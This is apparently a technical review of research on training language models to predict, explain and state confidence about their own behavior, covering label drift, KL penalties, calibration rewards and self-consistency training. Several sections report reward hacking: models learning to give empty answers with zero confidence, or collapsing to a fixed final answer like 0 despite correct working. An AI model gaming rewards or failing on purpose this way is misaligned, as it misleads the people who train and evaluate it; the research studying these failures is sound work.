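Training on the property set taught all four models to predict single responses but taught them almost nothing about their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar measured knowledge of these tendencies by asking the models how often they would behave in certain ways on the other behavioral tests, then correlating the answers with what the models did.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after |
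|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Showing the models the exact test questions before asking for a rate didn't change the correlations much. Llama's rose from 0.45 to 0.50, and DeepSeek's fell from 0.40 to 0.33.

Training on the rate set taught the models to predict their tendencies, but mostly those close to the training questions. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects, the correlation between stated and actual rates rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek but fell from 0.00 to −0.24 for Llama and from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma. The negative values mean that Llama and Gemma tended to predict lower rates for subjects on which they gave in more often. On PropensityBench, which measures misuse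 under pressure, Gemma's predictions improved from 0.12 to 0.72 when it could see the test questions, while Llama's fell from 0.51 to −0.13.

Binder and colleagues had found similar limits. Training did not make GPT-4o better at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", or whether its answer to a question would be correct. Accuracy on these tasks stayed between about 47% and 55%, close to chance. Within a single response, accuracy dropped from 61.6% for GPT-4o's first word to 15.1% for its second.

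Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains much of the information about its next response, so fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the prediction. A rate over many situations isn't present in the activity for any one of them, so training can only teach the model to associate a topic with a number. They propose several tests of this hypothesis. In one, the model would see all the questions behind a rate and estimate the rate directly. It would also predict its answer to each question separately, and the researchers would average those predictions. If the difficulty is in combining many answers, the second method should work better.

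This limits what a developer can conclude from a high score on fixed labels. The recipe works best on short answers that take little compute to sample, but self-prediction would be most valuable for long tasks and broad tendencies, where sampling takes much more.

### Keeping the labels current

The labels start to go out of date with the first training update, and any later fine-tuning, such as a safety update, makes them more outdated.

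New labels take little compute to produce when the answers are short. Refreshing Binder and colleagues' data takes at most 30,000 brief replies, and fewer if one reply supplies several labels. For example, the reply "Togo" supplies labels for its first letter, its second letter and whether it begins with a vowel. Rates take much more compute, since 1,000 labels at 100 replies per rate require 100,000 replies. Each refresh also requires another fine-tune.

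Re-elicitation takes less work than a full refresh because it needs only the test questions, and a developer can't interpret the score without it. With the old labels alone, Qwen appears to predict itself as well as Gemma does (0.949 and 0.942). Against their current behavior, Qwen scores 0.851 and Gemma 0.949. Llama also scores far below both on the old labels, although it predicts its current behavior better than Qwen does.

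Which behavior to measure depends on which model people will use. If the developer deploys the fine-tuned model, its predictions should match its new behavior, and keeping that behavior close to the original requires an extra training constraint. If the developer instead deploys the original and uses the fine-tuned copy only to predict the original's behavior, the old labels are correct, changes in the copy's behavior don't harm users, and the relevant score for Llama is 0.736.

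## Holding the behavior still while training the report

Fixed labels remove the incentive to change the target behavior, but they don't prevent drift. Guo and colleagues added a penalty that does. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict how its answer would change if a particular part of the prompt (the cue) were missing. They call these predictions explanations because each one indicates whether the cue affected the answer.

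Their loss has two terms:

L = E[−log P(label)] + λ · E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

P(label) is the probability the model gives to the correct explanation, so the first term falls as the model learns its labels. The labels come from a snapshot of the original model. In the second term, π₀ is the snapshot's policy on an ordinary input and π is the current model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the current model gives less probability to answers the snapshot often gave. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

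The penalty prevents large changes in behavior better than small ones, because it pushes the behavior back toward the snapshot's only weakly when the behavior has barely moved. If the snapshot answers "yes" 60% of the time, the penalty is about 0.005 when the current model does so 65% of the time, and 0.31 when it does so 90% of the time.

| Task | Input | Cue | Possible behavior | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
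| Hint-MMLU | Multiple-choice exam question | A hint, such as "Hint: A" | A, B, C or D | 14,042 |
| AITA | Reddit user's story about a personal conflict | Instruction to judge the person in a Reddit post | User is at fault or not | 24,966 |
| Refusal | Harmless or harmful request | Description of the user, such as a sex-education teacher | Comply or refuse | 25,810 |

The first two tasks concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In the third, a language model classifies each free-form response as a refusal or not.

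Explanation Match is the share of test questions on which the model's explanation exactly matches the correct one. Guo and colleagues calculate it twice, once against the snapshot's behavior and once against the trained model's behavior, elicited again after training. Behavioral Match is the share of test inputs on which the trained model gives the same answer as the snapshot, both with the cue and without it.

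Suppose the snapshot answers A when the prompt contains "Hint: A" and B when it doesn't. The label for the snapshot is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. By the end of training, the model has stopped following the hint and answers B in both cases. If it now predicts that removing the hint would leave its answer at B, the old label marks this prediction wrong even though it correctly describes the model's current behavior.

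### Explanations that follow the drift

With the penalty, the explanations matched the model's current behavior better than they matched the snapshot's behavior on all three tasks. On Hint-MMLU, Explanation Match was about 88% against the current behavior and 78.5% against the snapshot's. The original model, given a few examples in its prompt, had an Explanation Match of only 14% to 18% across the three tasks.

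The two scores can differ only on questions where the old and new behavior call for different explanations. On those questions, the model's explanation matched its current behavior 79% of the time for Hint-MMLU, 82% for AITA and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They found that explanations on Hint-MMLU also matched current behavior more often than old behavior in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

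The penalty reduced drift but didn't eliminate it. Behavioral Match on Hint-MMLU was about 80%, so on about a fifth of the questions the model gave a different answer to at least one version. Some of these differences may be sampling noise, since even an unchanged model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time would match itself on both versions only about 82% of the time. But noise alone would favor the old and new explanations equally, so it can't account for the 79%.

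Without the penalty, the explanations fit the old labels better than the model's current behavior on all three tasks. During training on Hint-MMLU, agreement with the snapshot's behavior fell to about 54%, versus 86% with the penalty. Most of the fall came in the first 1,000 steps, and almost all of it was in the answers given with the hint. Learning to describe the effect of hints had changed how the model responded to them. A penalty may not always be necessary. Blandfort and Pawar trained without one and found that Llama-3.3-70B's predictions fit its current behavior better than they fit the labels, though this was not true of Qwen2.5-72B.

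The model's behavior could also have become easier to explain. Guo and colleagues checked this on Hint-MMLU in two ways. First, they checked whether the model had collapsed into giving a single kind of answer, and found that it had not. The mix of behaviors stayed roughly the same, and the model was accurate both when it said its answer would change and when it said its answer would not.

Second, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behavior and explanations. If the new behavior were easier to explain, the copy should have learned to explain it better than the first model learned to explain the snapshot, but both scored 78.5%. The copy also explained the first model less accurately than the first model explained itself.

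Training this copy amounts to a second round of training with a refreshed snapshot, a step that Blandfort and Pawar did not take. The copy too explained its own behavior better than it explained the behavior its labels came from. The two behaviors must therefore have differed, so the process hadn't reached a fixed point.

### How closely the labels must match

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the labels agree with the model's current behavior throughout training. They first varied the penalty weight λ over five orders of magnitude. When λ was about 0.005 or higher, the explanations fit the model's current behavior better than the snapshot's. Behavioral Match also rose sharply at about 0.005, which is consistent with the proposal.

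In that experiment, a model that stayed close to the snapshot also stayed close to the snapshot's labels. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues generated new labels from the current model at every training step. They kept a chosen share of these labels correct and replaced the rest with random wrong answers. When at least 70% were correct, the explanations fit the current model's behavior better than the snapshot's. When 60% or fewer were correct, the explanations' accuracy collapsed for both models. Behavioral Match with the snapshot stayed near 0.5 throughout, so closeness to the snapshot can't explain the difference.

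The 70% threshold is probably specific to this setup. The experiment used a learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) five times higher than usual. At the usual rate, wrong labels reduced accuracy only slightly, even when they were common. The task is still possible when 60% of the labels are correct, because the correct answer is still more common than any wrong one. It is unsurprising that the explanations fit the current behavior above the threshold, since most of the labels described it.

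Regenerating the labels at every step amounts to a stop-gradient on the current policy, so training did not reward the model for becoming easier to predict, and the penalty was still pulling the behavior toward the snapshot. Even so, the behavior changed, and the model matched the snapshot on both versions of a question only about half the time.

The high learning rate may have caused much of this drift, because higher rates also lowered Behavioral Match when the labels were fixed. The experiment had no comparison run in which gradients could flow through the behavior, so it can't show how much further the behavior would have drifted with an incentive to change.

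Refreshing the labels may matter less when training changes the model only slightly. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own behavior, mostly using labels from the original model. Periodically recomputing the labels from the current model made no significant difference to performance. They had expected fixed labels to be adequate because they used LoRA, whose updates were small enough to preserve much of the original behavior.

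The labels can also come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B, while still penalizing Qwen for departing from its original behavior. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. With every mixture of labels, Qwen's explanations fit its own current behavior better than they fit the original behavior of either model. Reusing another model's labels would reduce the sampling a developer has to do, but it made the explanations less accurate. Explanation Match against current behavior fell from 88% with only Qwen's labels to 69% with only Llama's.

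This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed 70% threshold. Qwen's behavior matched Llama's only about 55% of the time after training, so Llama's labels probably never reached 70% agreement with Qwen's current behavior.

### Evidence against the hypothesis

The learning-rate experiment is the strongest evidence against the proposed explanation. Guo and colleagues compared six learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001, with fixed labels and the penalty on. Higher rates moved the behavior further from the snapshot, so the labels agreed less with the model's current behavior. Yet the explanations' advantage on current behavior grew at higher rates, from none at the lowest. If agreement produces coupling, that advantage should have shrunk.

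They don't establish why this happens, but suggest that large training steps may push the model to reuse the mechanisms that produce its answers when it explains them. Guo and colleagues say in the abstract of a conference version that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar to the behavior, but the learning-rate results don't support a claim that strong.

Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. Suppose whenever the old and new explanations differ, the model gives the new one 80% of the time and the old one 20% of the time. If they differ on 5% of questions, Explanation Match is 3 percentage points higher against the current behavior than against the snapshot's. If they differ on 50%, the gap is 30 points. A larger gap can therefore mean more drift rather than stronger coupling. A better measure is the share of disagreements in which the explanation fits current behavior,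 such as the 79% on Hint-MMLU. However, arithmetic can't explain the runs without a penalty, where the behavior changed a lot and the order reversed.

The number of trainable weights also seems to matter. Most of these experiments updated all of Qwen's weights, but Guo and colleagues also trained with LoRA at different ranks, which set how many weights it adds. The advantage on current behavior was absent or slightly negative up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and increased up to rank 256. The behavior drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift doesn't fully explain the missing advantage at low ranks.

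### Shared activations

Guo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether answers and explanations depend on the same internal activity. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to the first question but not the second. They copied the activations at one layer and one token from the first question's run into the second's, then measured how far the model's answer shifted toward its answer to the first question. They did the same copying while the model was explaining itself, which was possible because the request for an explanation contains the original question.

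Some copies had a large effect and others almost none. The effects on answers and on explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 in the original Qwen. Training with the penalty therefore seems to make explanations depend on much the same activations as answers. This would help explain why the explanations follow drift, since a change in those activations would affect both.

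These correlations concern the model's answer with the hint. A correct explanation must also state the answer the model would give without the hint, and the evidence there is weaker. Copying activations from a "would change" question into a "would not change" question shifted the no-hint answer and the explanation together, but copying in the opposite direction did not. The effects were also about half as large, and the measurements were noisier because the two prompts did not share the copied tokens.

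### When other training changes the behavior

In their experiment with Claude's answers, Binder and colleagues changed the model's behavior after training it to predict itself. Guo and colleagues ran the two kinds of training together. Their first test used nonsense science questions in the Hint-MMLU format, such as which label belongs to an invented crystal. The model learned answers to these questions but received no explanation labels for them. It still explained its behavior on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time.

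The model was correct on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. Part of this task is easy, because the model follows the hint when it has no learned answer, so predicting that its answer would change without the hint is right about three times in four. But it also has to name the answer it would give without the hint, and those answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters. A model given the same explanation training without the nonsense questions explained these answers only at chance level.

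Guo and colleagues then mixed in more realistic training data. They combined Hint-MMLU with either real user conversations or unusually warm replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic. They combined the refusal task with either ordinary web text or direct refusals of harmful requests. All four combinations changed the model's behavior despite the penalty. In each case, the model's explanations matched its new behavior better than they matched the snapshot's. They also matched the new behavior better than the explanations of a model trained without the extra data did, so the model wasn't succeeding only where its behavior had stayed the same.

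This could save a developer from making new explanation labels whenever another part of training changes the model. But the explanation training ran throughout these tests, so they don't show whether the explanations would still match the model's behavior if it changed after that training ended.

### What the penalty costs

A penalty limits changes the developer wants as well as unwanted drift. Suppose safety training teaches a model to ignore misleading hints, but the penalty holds it to a snapshot that follows them. The penalty's weight, λ, then helps determine how much the model still follows the hints. A developer can avoid this conflict by finishing all other training before taking the snapshot.

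Karvonen and colleagues recommend this order after testing a similar penalty on Qwen3-8B. They applied it to ordinary chat data in 1% of the training examples. The average divergence from the original model on test conversations was only 0.03, which they compare to storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The penalty also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which their usual fine-tuning weakened. The penalty did not make the model's predictions more accurate. They suggest this is because the model showed no privileged access, so keeping its behavior fixed gave it no extra information.

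To use the penalty, the developer must also keep the snapshot, or record its probabilities, and choose inputs on which to compare it with the current model. The penalty directly restrains behavior only on those inputs. Training can still change behavior on other inputs because the model uses the same weights for all of them. After Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on refusal explanations and web text, its score fell by 6.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by about 5 points on grade-school math problems. The web text may have caused some of these declines.

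Keeping behavior closer to the snapshot can also make the reports less accurate. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. In one experiment, they varied how far the model's output probabilities could diverge from the original's. A divergence of 0.1 was enough for the model to report on most of the neurons they tried, but a neuron in a late layer, read early in the text, needed 3.0. Removing the penalty on divergence improved the reports.

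Tang and colleagues also found little of the coupling that Guo and colleagues describe. Overall, the reports fit the neurons' old recorded values slightly better than their current ones, although in late layers they fit the current values better. Tang and colleagues suggest that reporting activations is less like what language models learn in ordinary training than answering questions about hints or refusals is.

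The researchers also tried a stricter design, in which the added LoRA weights were off while the model read the text and on only while it answered the question about the neuron, so training could not change the neuron's activation on that text. The reports remained about as accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports did not track the new value. The model was evidently inferring the activation from other information rather than reading it. Training on overwritten values fixed much of this problem when the added weights were on throughout, but not in the stricter design.

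The evidence for coupling itself comes from narrow tasks. Guo and colleagues trained each model to explain one task, with one kind of cue, a fixed form of explanation and two to four possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results with planted hints may overstate general performance. They cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

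The training also needs cues that change the behavior reasonably often. Otherwise, a model can score well by always saying that nothing would change. Removing the description of the user almost never turned a helpful answer from Qwen into a refusal, so the model had few examples of that change, and it never learned to predict it.

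## Reinforcement learning with joint and separated rewards

The fine-tuning studies so far trained a model's predictions and tried to leave its behavior unchanged. Reinforcement learning makes every token of a high-scoring response more likely. If a response contains both a behavior and a prediction of that behavior, a reward for accurate prediction also reinforces whichever behavior was easy to predict, through the behavior term of the two-term gradient.

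Researchers have studied this most closely in models that state their confidence in their own answers. The model answers a question and adds a number q, its estimated probability that the answer is correct. The self-prediction is q, and the target behavior is answering correctly. The model can't change the answer key, so it can rarely guarantee a correct answer, but it can easily guarantee a wrong one by writing nonsense.

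Suppose the only reward is the negative Brier score, and the model samples two responses to a hard question. One is an honest attempt with a confidence of 0.5, which earns −0.25 whether or not it is right. The other is an empty answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's average reward, here −0.125, from each reward to get the response's advantage. The advantage is +0.125 for the empty answer and −0.125 for the attempt, so training makes the model more likely to write nothing.

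### Adding a reward for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by also paying for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives each response a reward of

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

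For any given answer, the best confidence is therefore q = p, which earns p², so a calibrated answer earns more the more likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. For example, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 when given with zero confidence, while a calibrated answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01.

Their second result compares only calibrated answers, but models usually start out overconfident. By the same formula, an attempt has a negative expected reward when q is more than twice p. A model that states 0.9 on questions it gets right 30% of the time earns −0.27 on average. It would earn more by failing deliberately and stating zero confidence. It would earn even more (0.09) by still attempting the questions and stating 0.3, and training can reach that gradually because each small reduction in q raises the expected reward. With q held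 fixed, the expected reward rises with p at a rate of 2q, so RLCR never rewards a model for becoming less accurate at the confidence it already states.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness. On math problems, the error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost identical.

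### How much weight calibration can bear

The result depends on the relative weight of the reward's two parts. Damani and colleagues give a general condition for a reward of λc − S(q, c), where λ is the weight on correctness and S is the loss from a proper scoring rule. The reward favors correct answers only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. For the Brier loss this difference is 1 − 2p, which reaches 1 when p is 0. The smallest weight that works is therefore 1, which is the weight RLCR uses.

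What happens beyond the limit follows from their formula, though they don't work it out. Doubling the weight on calibration gives a calibrated answer an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.3 this is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the surely wrong answer has a higher expected reward, as it does for every p between 0 and 0.5. The last column below replaces the Brier loss with the logarithmic loss, another proper scoring rule.

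| Chance of being right (p) | RLCR | Calibration weight doubled | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (surely wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the doubled weight, an attempt with a 10% chance also earns more than one with a 30% chance, so the reward can favor the worse of two honest attempts.

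The logarithmic loss has no upper bound, so no finite weight on correctness satisfies the condition. Damani and colleagues tested this loss on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to guess the next draw. If the model was very unsure, it could answer "−1" with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic loss gave that answer to nearly every question, so it had an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration. The model trained with the Brier loss had an accuracy of 34.4%.

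On HotpotQA the logarithmic version did not collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, a little below RLCR's. Damani and colleagues suggest that collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy task's instructions also gave the model the option of failing deliberately, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover it. A reward can therefore favor deliberate failure throughout a training run without producing it.

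### The same reward on all or part of the response

Damani and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the control that was missing from the work on small self-predicting networks. They took the model that already answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier reward alone, with no reward for correctness. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When it applied only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence, accuracy was 62.0%.

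Both versions started from the same model and used the same reward, so the collapse must have come from letting the reward act on the answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that the incentive can take over a language model's visible behavior, and that keeping the reward from acting on the answer is enough to prevent the collapse. The remaining one-point fall could be drift or noise.

The restricted version also suits a developer who wants a finished model to describe itself, because the training doesn't reward changes to the model's answers. The restricted version had a calibration error of 0.08, worse than RLCR's 0.03. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained for accuracy is a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs have become less varied, and that learning accuracy and calibration together helps with both.

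### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, train both skills together but keep their rewards apart. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question. Each contains the reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then a confidence.
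2. Each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Each confidence has a label that is half the group's average accuracy and half the correctness of its own answer. It earns more the closer it is to the label, and the algorithm computes a second set of advantages from these rewards.
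4. A token mask applies the first set of advantages only to the reasoning and answer, and the second only to the confidence.

If three of the eight answers are correct, the group average is 0.375, and the label is about 0.69 for each correct response and 0.19 for each wrong one. Using the group average makes the labels less noisy than a single right-or-wrong score would, while the response's own score teaches the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

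The mask acts as a stop-gradient. The confidence reward depends on whether the current model's answers are correct, but it can't reinforce answers for being easy to judge. Because the answer comes first, the stated confidence also can't influence it within the response.

The confidence reward, which is the negative absolute difference between confidence and label, is flawed because it is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that couldn't distinguish its correct responses from its wrong ones would do best by always stating 0.19, the more common label, although it is right 37.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues prove that separately trained confidence is accurate on average, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they use.

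### Whether accuracy and calibration must conflict

Ma and colleagues also give a proof that accuracy and calibration interfere when one reward is used for both. They assume that the model is overconfident, so that its average confidence C on a question exceeds its accuracy A, and that its correct responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Under these assumptions, the direction that improves accuracy partly opposes the direction that improves calibration. Making confident responses rarer lowers average confidence, but it also removes many correct answers.

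The proof differentiates the calibration loss only through the confidence and holds accuracy constant. A joint reward also acts on the answers, so accuracy should vary too. With a squared loss, the measure of agreement in the proof is −2(C − A) · Cov(q, c), which is negative. Including the missing term changes it to

2(C − A) · (Var(c) − Cov(q, c)),

which is positive, because the variance of c is larger than its covariance with q for any overconfident model whose answers vary in correctness. An overconfident model can also close the gap by being right more often. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a joint reward like RLCR's must cost accuracy, and the question is an empirical one.

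Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and averaged the results over five sets of competition and exam questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's accuracy was 4.3 percentage points above RLCR's, while its calibration error was only slightly lower. Ma and colleagues describe DCPO as level with ordinary training because the GRPO model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. When it had to state one, it scored 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR. Unlike the RLCR model, the GRPO model had never practiced stating a confidence, so neither figure is quite the right baseline. RLCR lowered accuracy by between 1 and 4 points in this experiment.

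Other evidence on that loss of accuracy is mixed. Damani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at most about a point in their main experiments. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses an algebraically identical reward and reports no loss of reasoning accuracy. Ma and colleagues found losses in two further models, including a fall from 36.3% to 28.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on one math test.

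The difficulty of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lost almost no accuracy on the easiest of the five tests, but on the very hard 2024 AIME competition it scored 32.8%, against 40.0% or more for GRPO. This may be because RLCR gives the model less incentive to improve on questions it finds hard. A reward for correctness alone rises with p at the same rate on every question, while RLCR's rises at a rate of 2q, which is 1.8 where the model states 0.9 and only 0.4 where it states 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, would cancel part of this difference, but Damani and colleagues left that step out. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the AIME test has only 30 problems.

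### What the mask leaves open

The mask controls which tokens a reward can reinforce, but the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so training the confidence can still change the answers. Training a separate confidence head on a frozen model would prevent this.

DCPO's scores can't show how large this drift is, because the correctness reward changes the answers at the same time. Equal average accuracy wouldn't rule out drift either, since a model could lose 50 correct answers and gain 50 others. To isolate the effect of the confidence reward, a developer could train a second copy in the same way but without that reward, then compare the two models' answers question by question, allowing for variation between repeated runs.

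In one ablation, Ma and colleagues made the calibration training off-policy, so that it no longer used fresh responses from the current model, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%. They attribute the drop to interference with reasoning the model had already learned. Behavioral drift through shared weights could cause such a drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

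In RLCR and DCPO, an answer key limits what the model can gain by changing its behavior. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key. The model answered each math problem 32 times. The most common final answer became the label, and every response that gave it received a reward of 1. The majority vote in effect predicts what the model will usually say, and the model is rewarded for matching that prediction.

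If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, the majority answer is usually "yes" and training makes "yes" more likely. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate how much one update can raise the probability of the majority answer when a penalty of strength β discourages change. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, repeated updates of that size would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. A real training step makes only part of this change. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the probability still converges to 1, provided the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result and notes that it holds whether or not the answer is correct.

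Yet the method works well at first. On two of three training sets, Shafayat and colleagues' model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the true answers, and on all three its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Agreement between the responses jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

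*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a similar collapse more clearly, in a smaller model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. Because all of its responses gave the same final answer, 0, they all earned the full reward. The model could evidently still solve the problems, and training had changed only the final answer, which was the part the reward measured.

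*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same collapse in three other Qwen models, although a variant trained on both original and rephrased questions stayed stable. He et al. tried five rewards based on either a model's certainty or its agreement with itself. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps.

Small training sets were an exception. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 or fewer problems but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon settles on one answer per problem, so every response earns the same reward, leaving nothing to reinforce. With a steady supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding any shortcut that produces agreement on all of them.

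### Why wrong labels do little harm at first

Majority votes are often wrong, so the early gains need explaining. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same responses. In five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. A wrong label therefore did little damage unless many wrong labels shifted the update in the same direction.

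To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a single rule that favored short wrong responses over long correct ones destroyed it.

This fits both the early success and the later collapse. At first the model makes different mistakes on different problems, and they cancel. Once it answers 0 to everything, it makes the same mistake on every problem, so the mistakes no longer cancel. However, Wilson and colleagues did not study a collapsed model, and in their runs training on the true answers still gave better final results.

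Their finding may also be relevant to the incentive in self-prediction. Pushes toward "yes" on some questions and "no" on others might largely cancel across a batch, but a push toward something that makes every response easier to predict, such as always opening with the same word, would accumulate. If so, an incentive that looks weak on each question could still change the model substantially, and a test on single questions would miss it.

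### Labels from a fixed checkpoint

Shafayat and colleagues also tried collecting majority votes from the original model once and training on those stored labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to what constantly updated votes had achieved. The model can no longer earn a reward on every problem by ending each response with 0, because 0 is rewarded only on problems where the stored answer is 0.

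The fixed labels prevented the collapse in this experiment, which used one model and a limited number of steps. The labels can't correct the original model's mistakes, and training still rewards the model for repeating them.

Refreshing the labels at every step creates no incentive to change the behavior when training updates only the prediction. But majority-vote training also reinforces the answers that match the labels, and those answers then determine the next labels. The algorithm treats each vote as a constant when computing the update, but this doesn't prevent the feedback. To prevent it, the developer has to either keep the labels fixed or not reward the answers.

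### Rewarding reasoning that makes the model predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a second model, the simulator, to make the prediction. The model being trained answers a multiple-choice question that contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors one option, and writes out its reasoning. The simulator reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, training reinforces the reasoning. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to include the cue's influence, and training uses the rewritten version if the simulator then predicts correctly.

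The reward is meant to make the reasoning reveal whether the cue mattered, but the model could also earn it by behaving in ways that are easier to guess. The reward can change the behavior in two ways. First, training reinforces the whole response to the cued question, including the answer. Hase and Potts give a response five times the usual weight if the simulator predicted correctly with its reasoning and incorrectly without it. This happens mostly when the model has followed the cue, so the extra weight also teaches the model to follow cues. They report that weights above five can increase the influence of cues and lower weights can reduce it. They chose five partly because it kept the influence roughly constant in large models.

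Second, the model's answer to the question without the cue can change. The model gives that answer in a separate run, so the reward doesn't reinforce it directly, but training can still change it because both runs use the same weights. To keep it steady, Hase and Potts add many of the model's own answers to questions without cues to the training data. They collect new answers in each round, which holds the model to its recent behavior, so its answers could still drift slowly over several rounds.

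DCPO's mask would not solve the problem here. A confidence stated after the answer has its own tokens, but this reasoning comes before the answer and helps produce it, so any reward that changes the reasoning can also change the answer.

To measure whether the behavior became easier to predict, Hase and Potts use a second simulator that receives the question and the answer but not the reasoning. If its predictions improve, the answers themselves must have become more predictable. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on four datasets. One set of runs used cues, and another used questions that a language model had altered in more varied ways.

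In the tests with cues, the simulator that read the reasoning improved by 31 to 48 points on a score that combines detecting when the cue mattered with avoiding false alarms. The simulator without the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from the model's written reasoning. On one dataset, the reasoning revealed the cue's influence in 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%.

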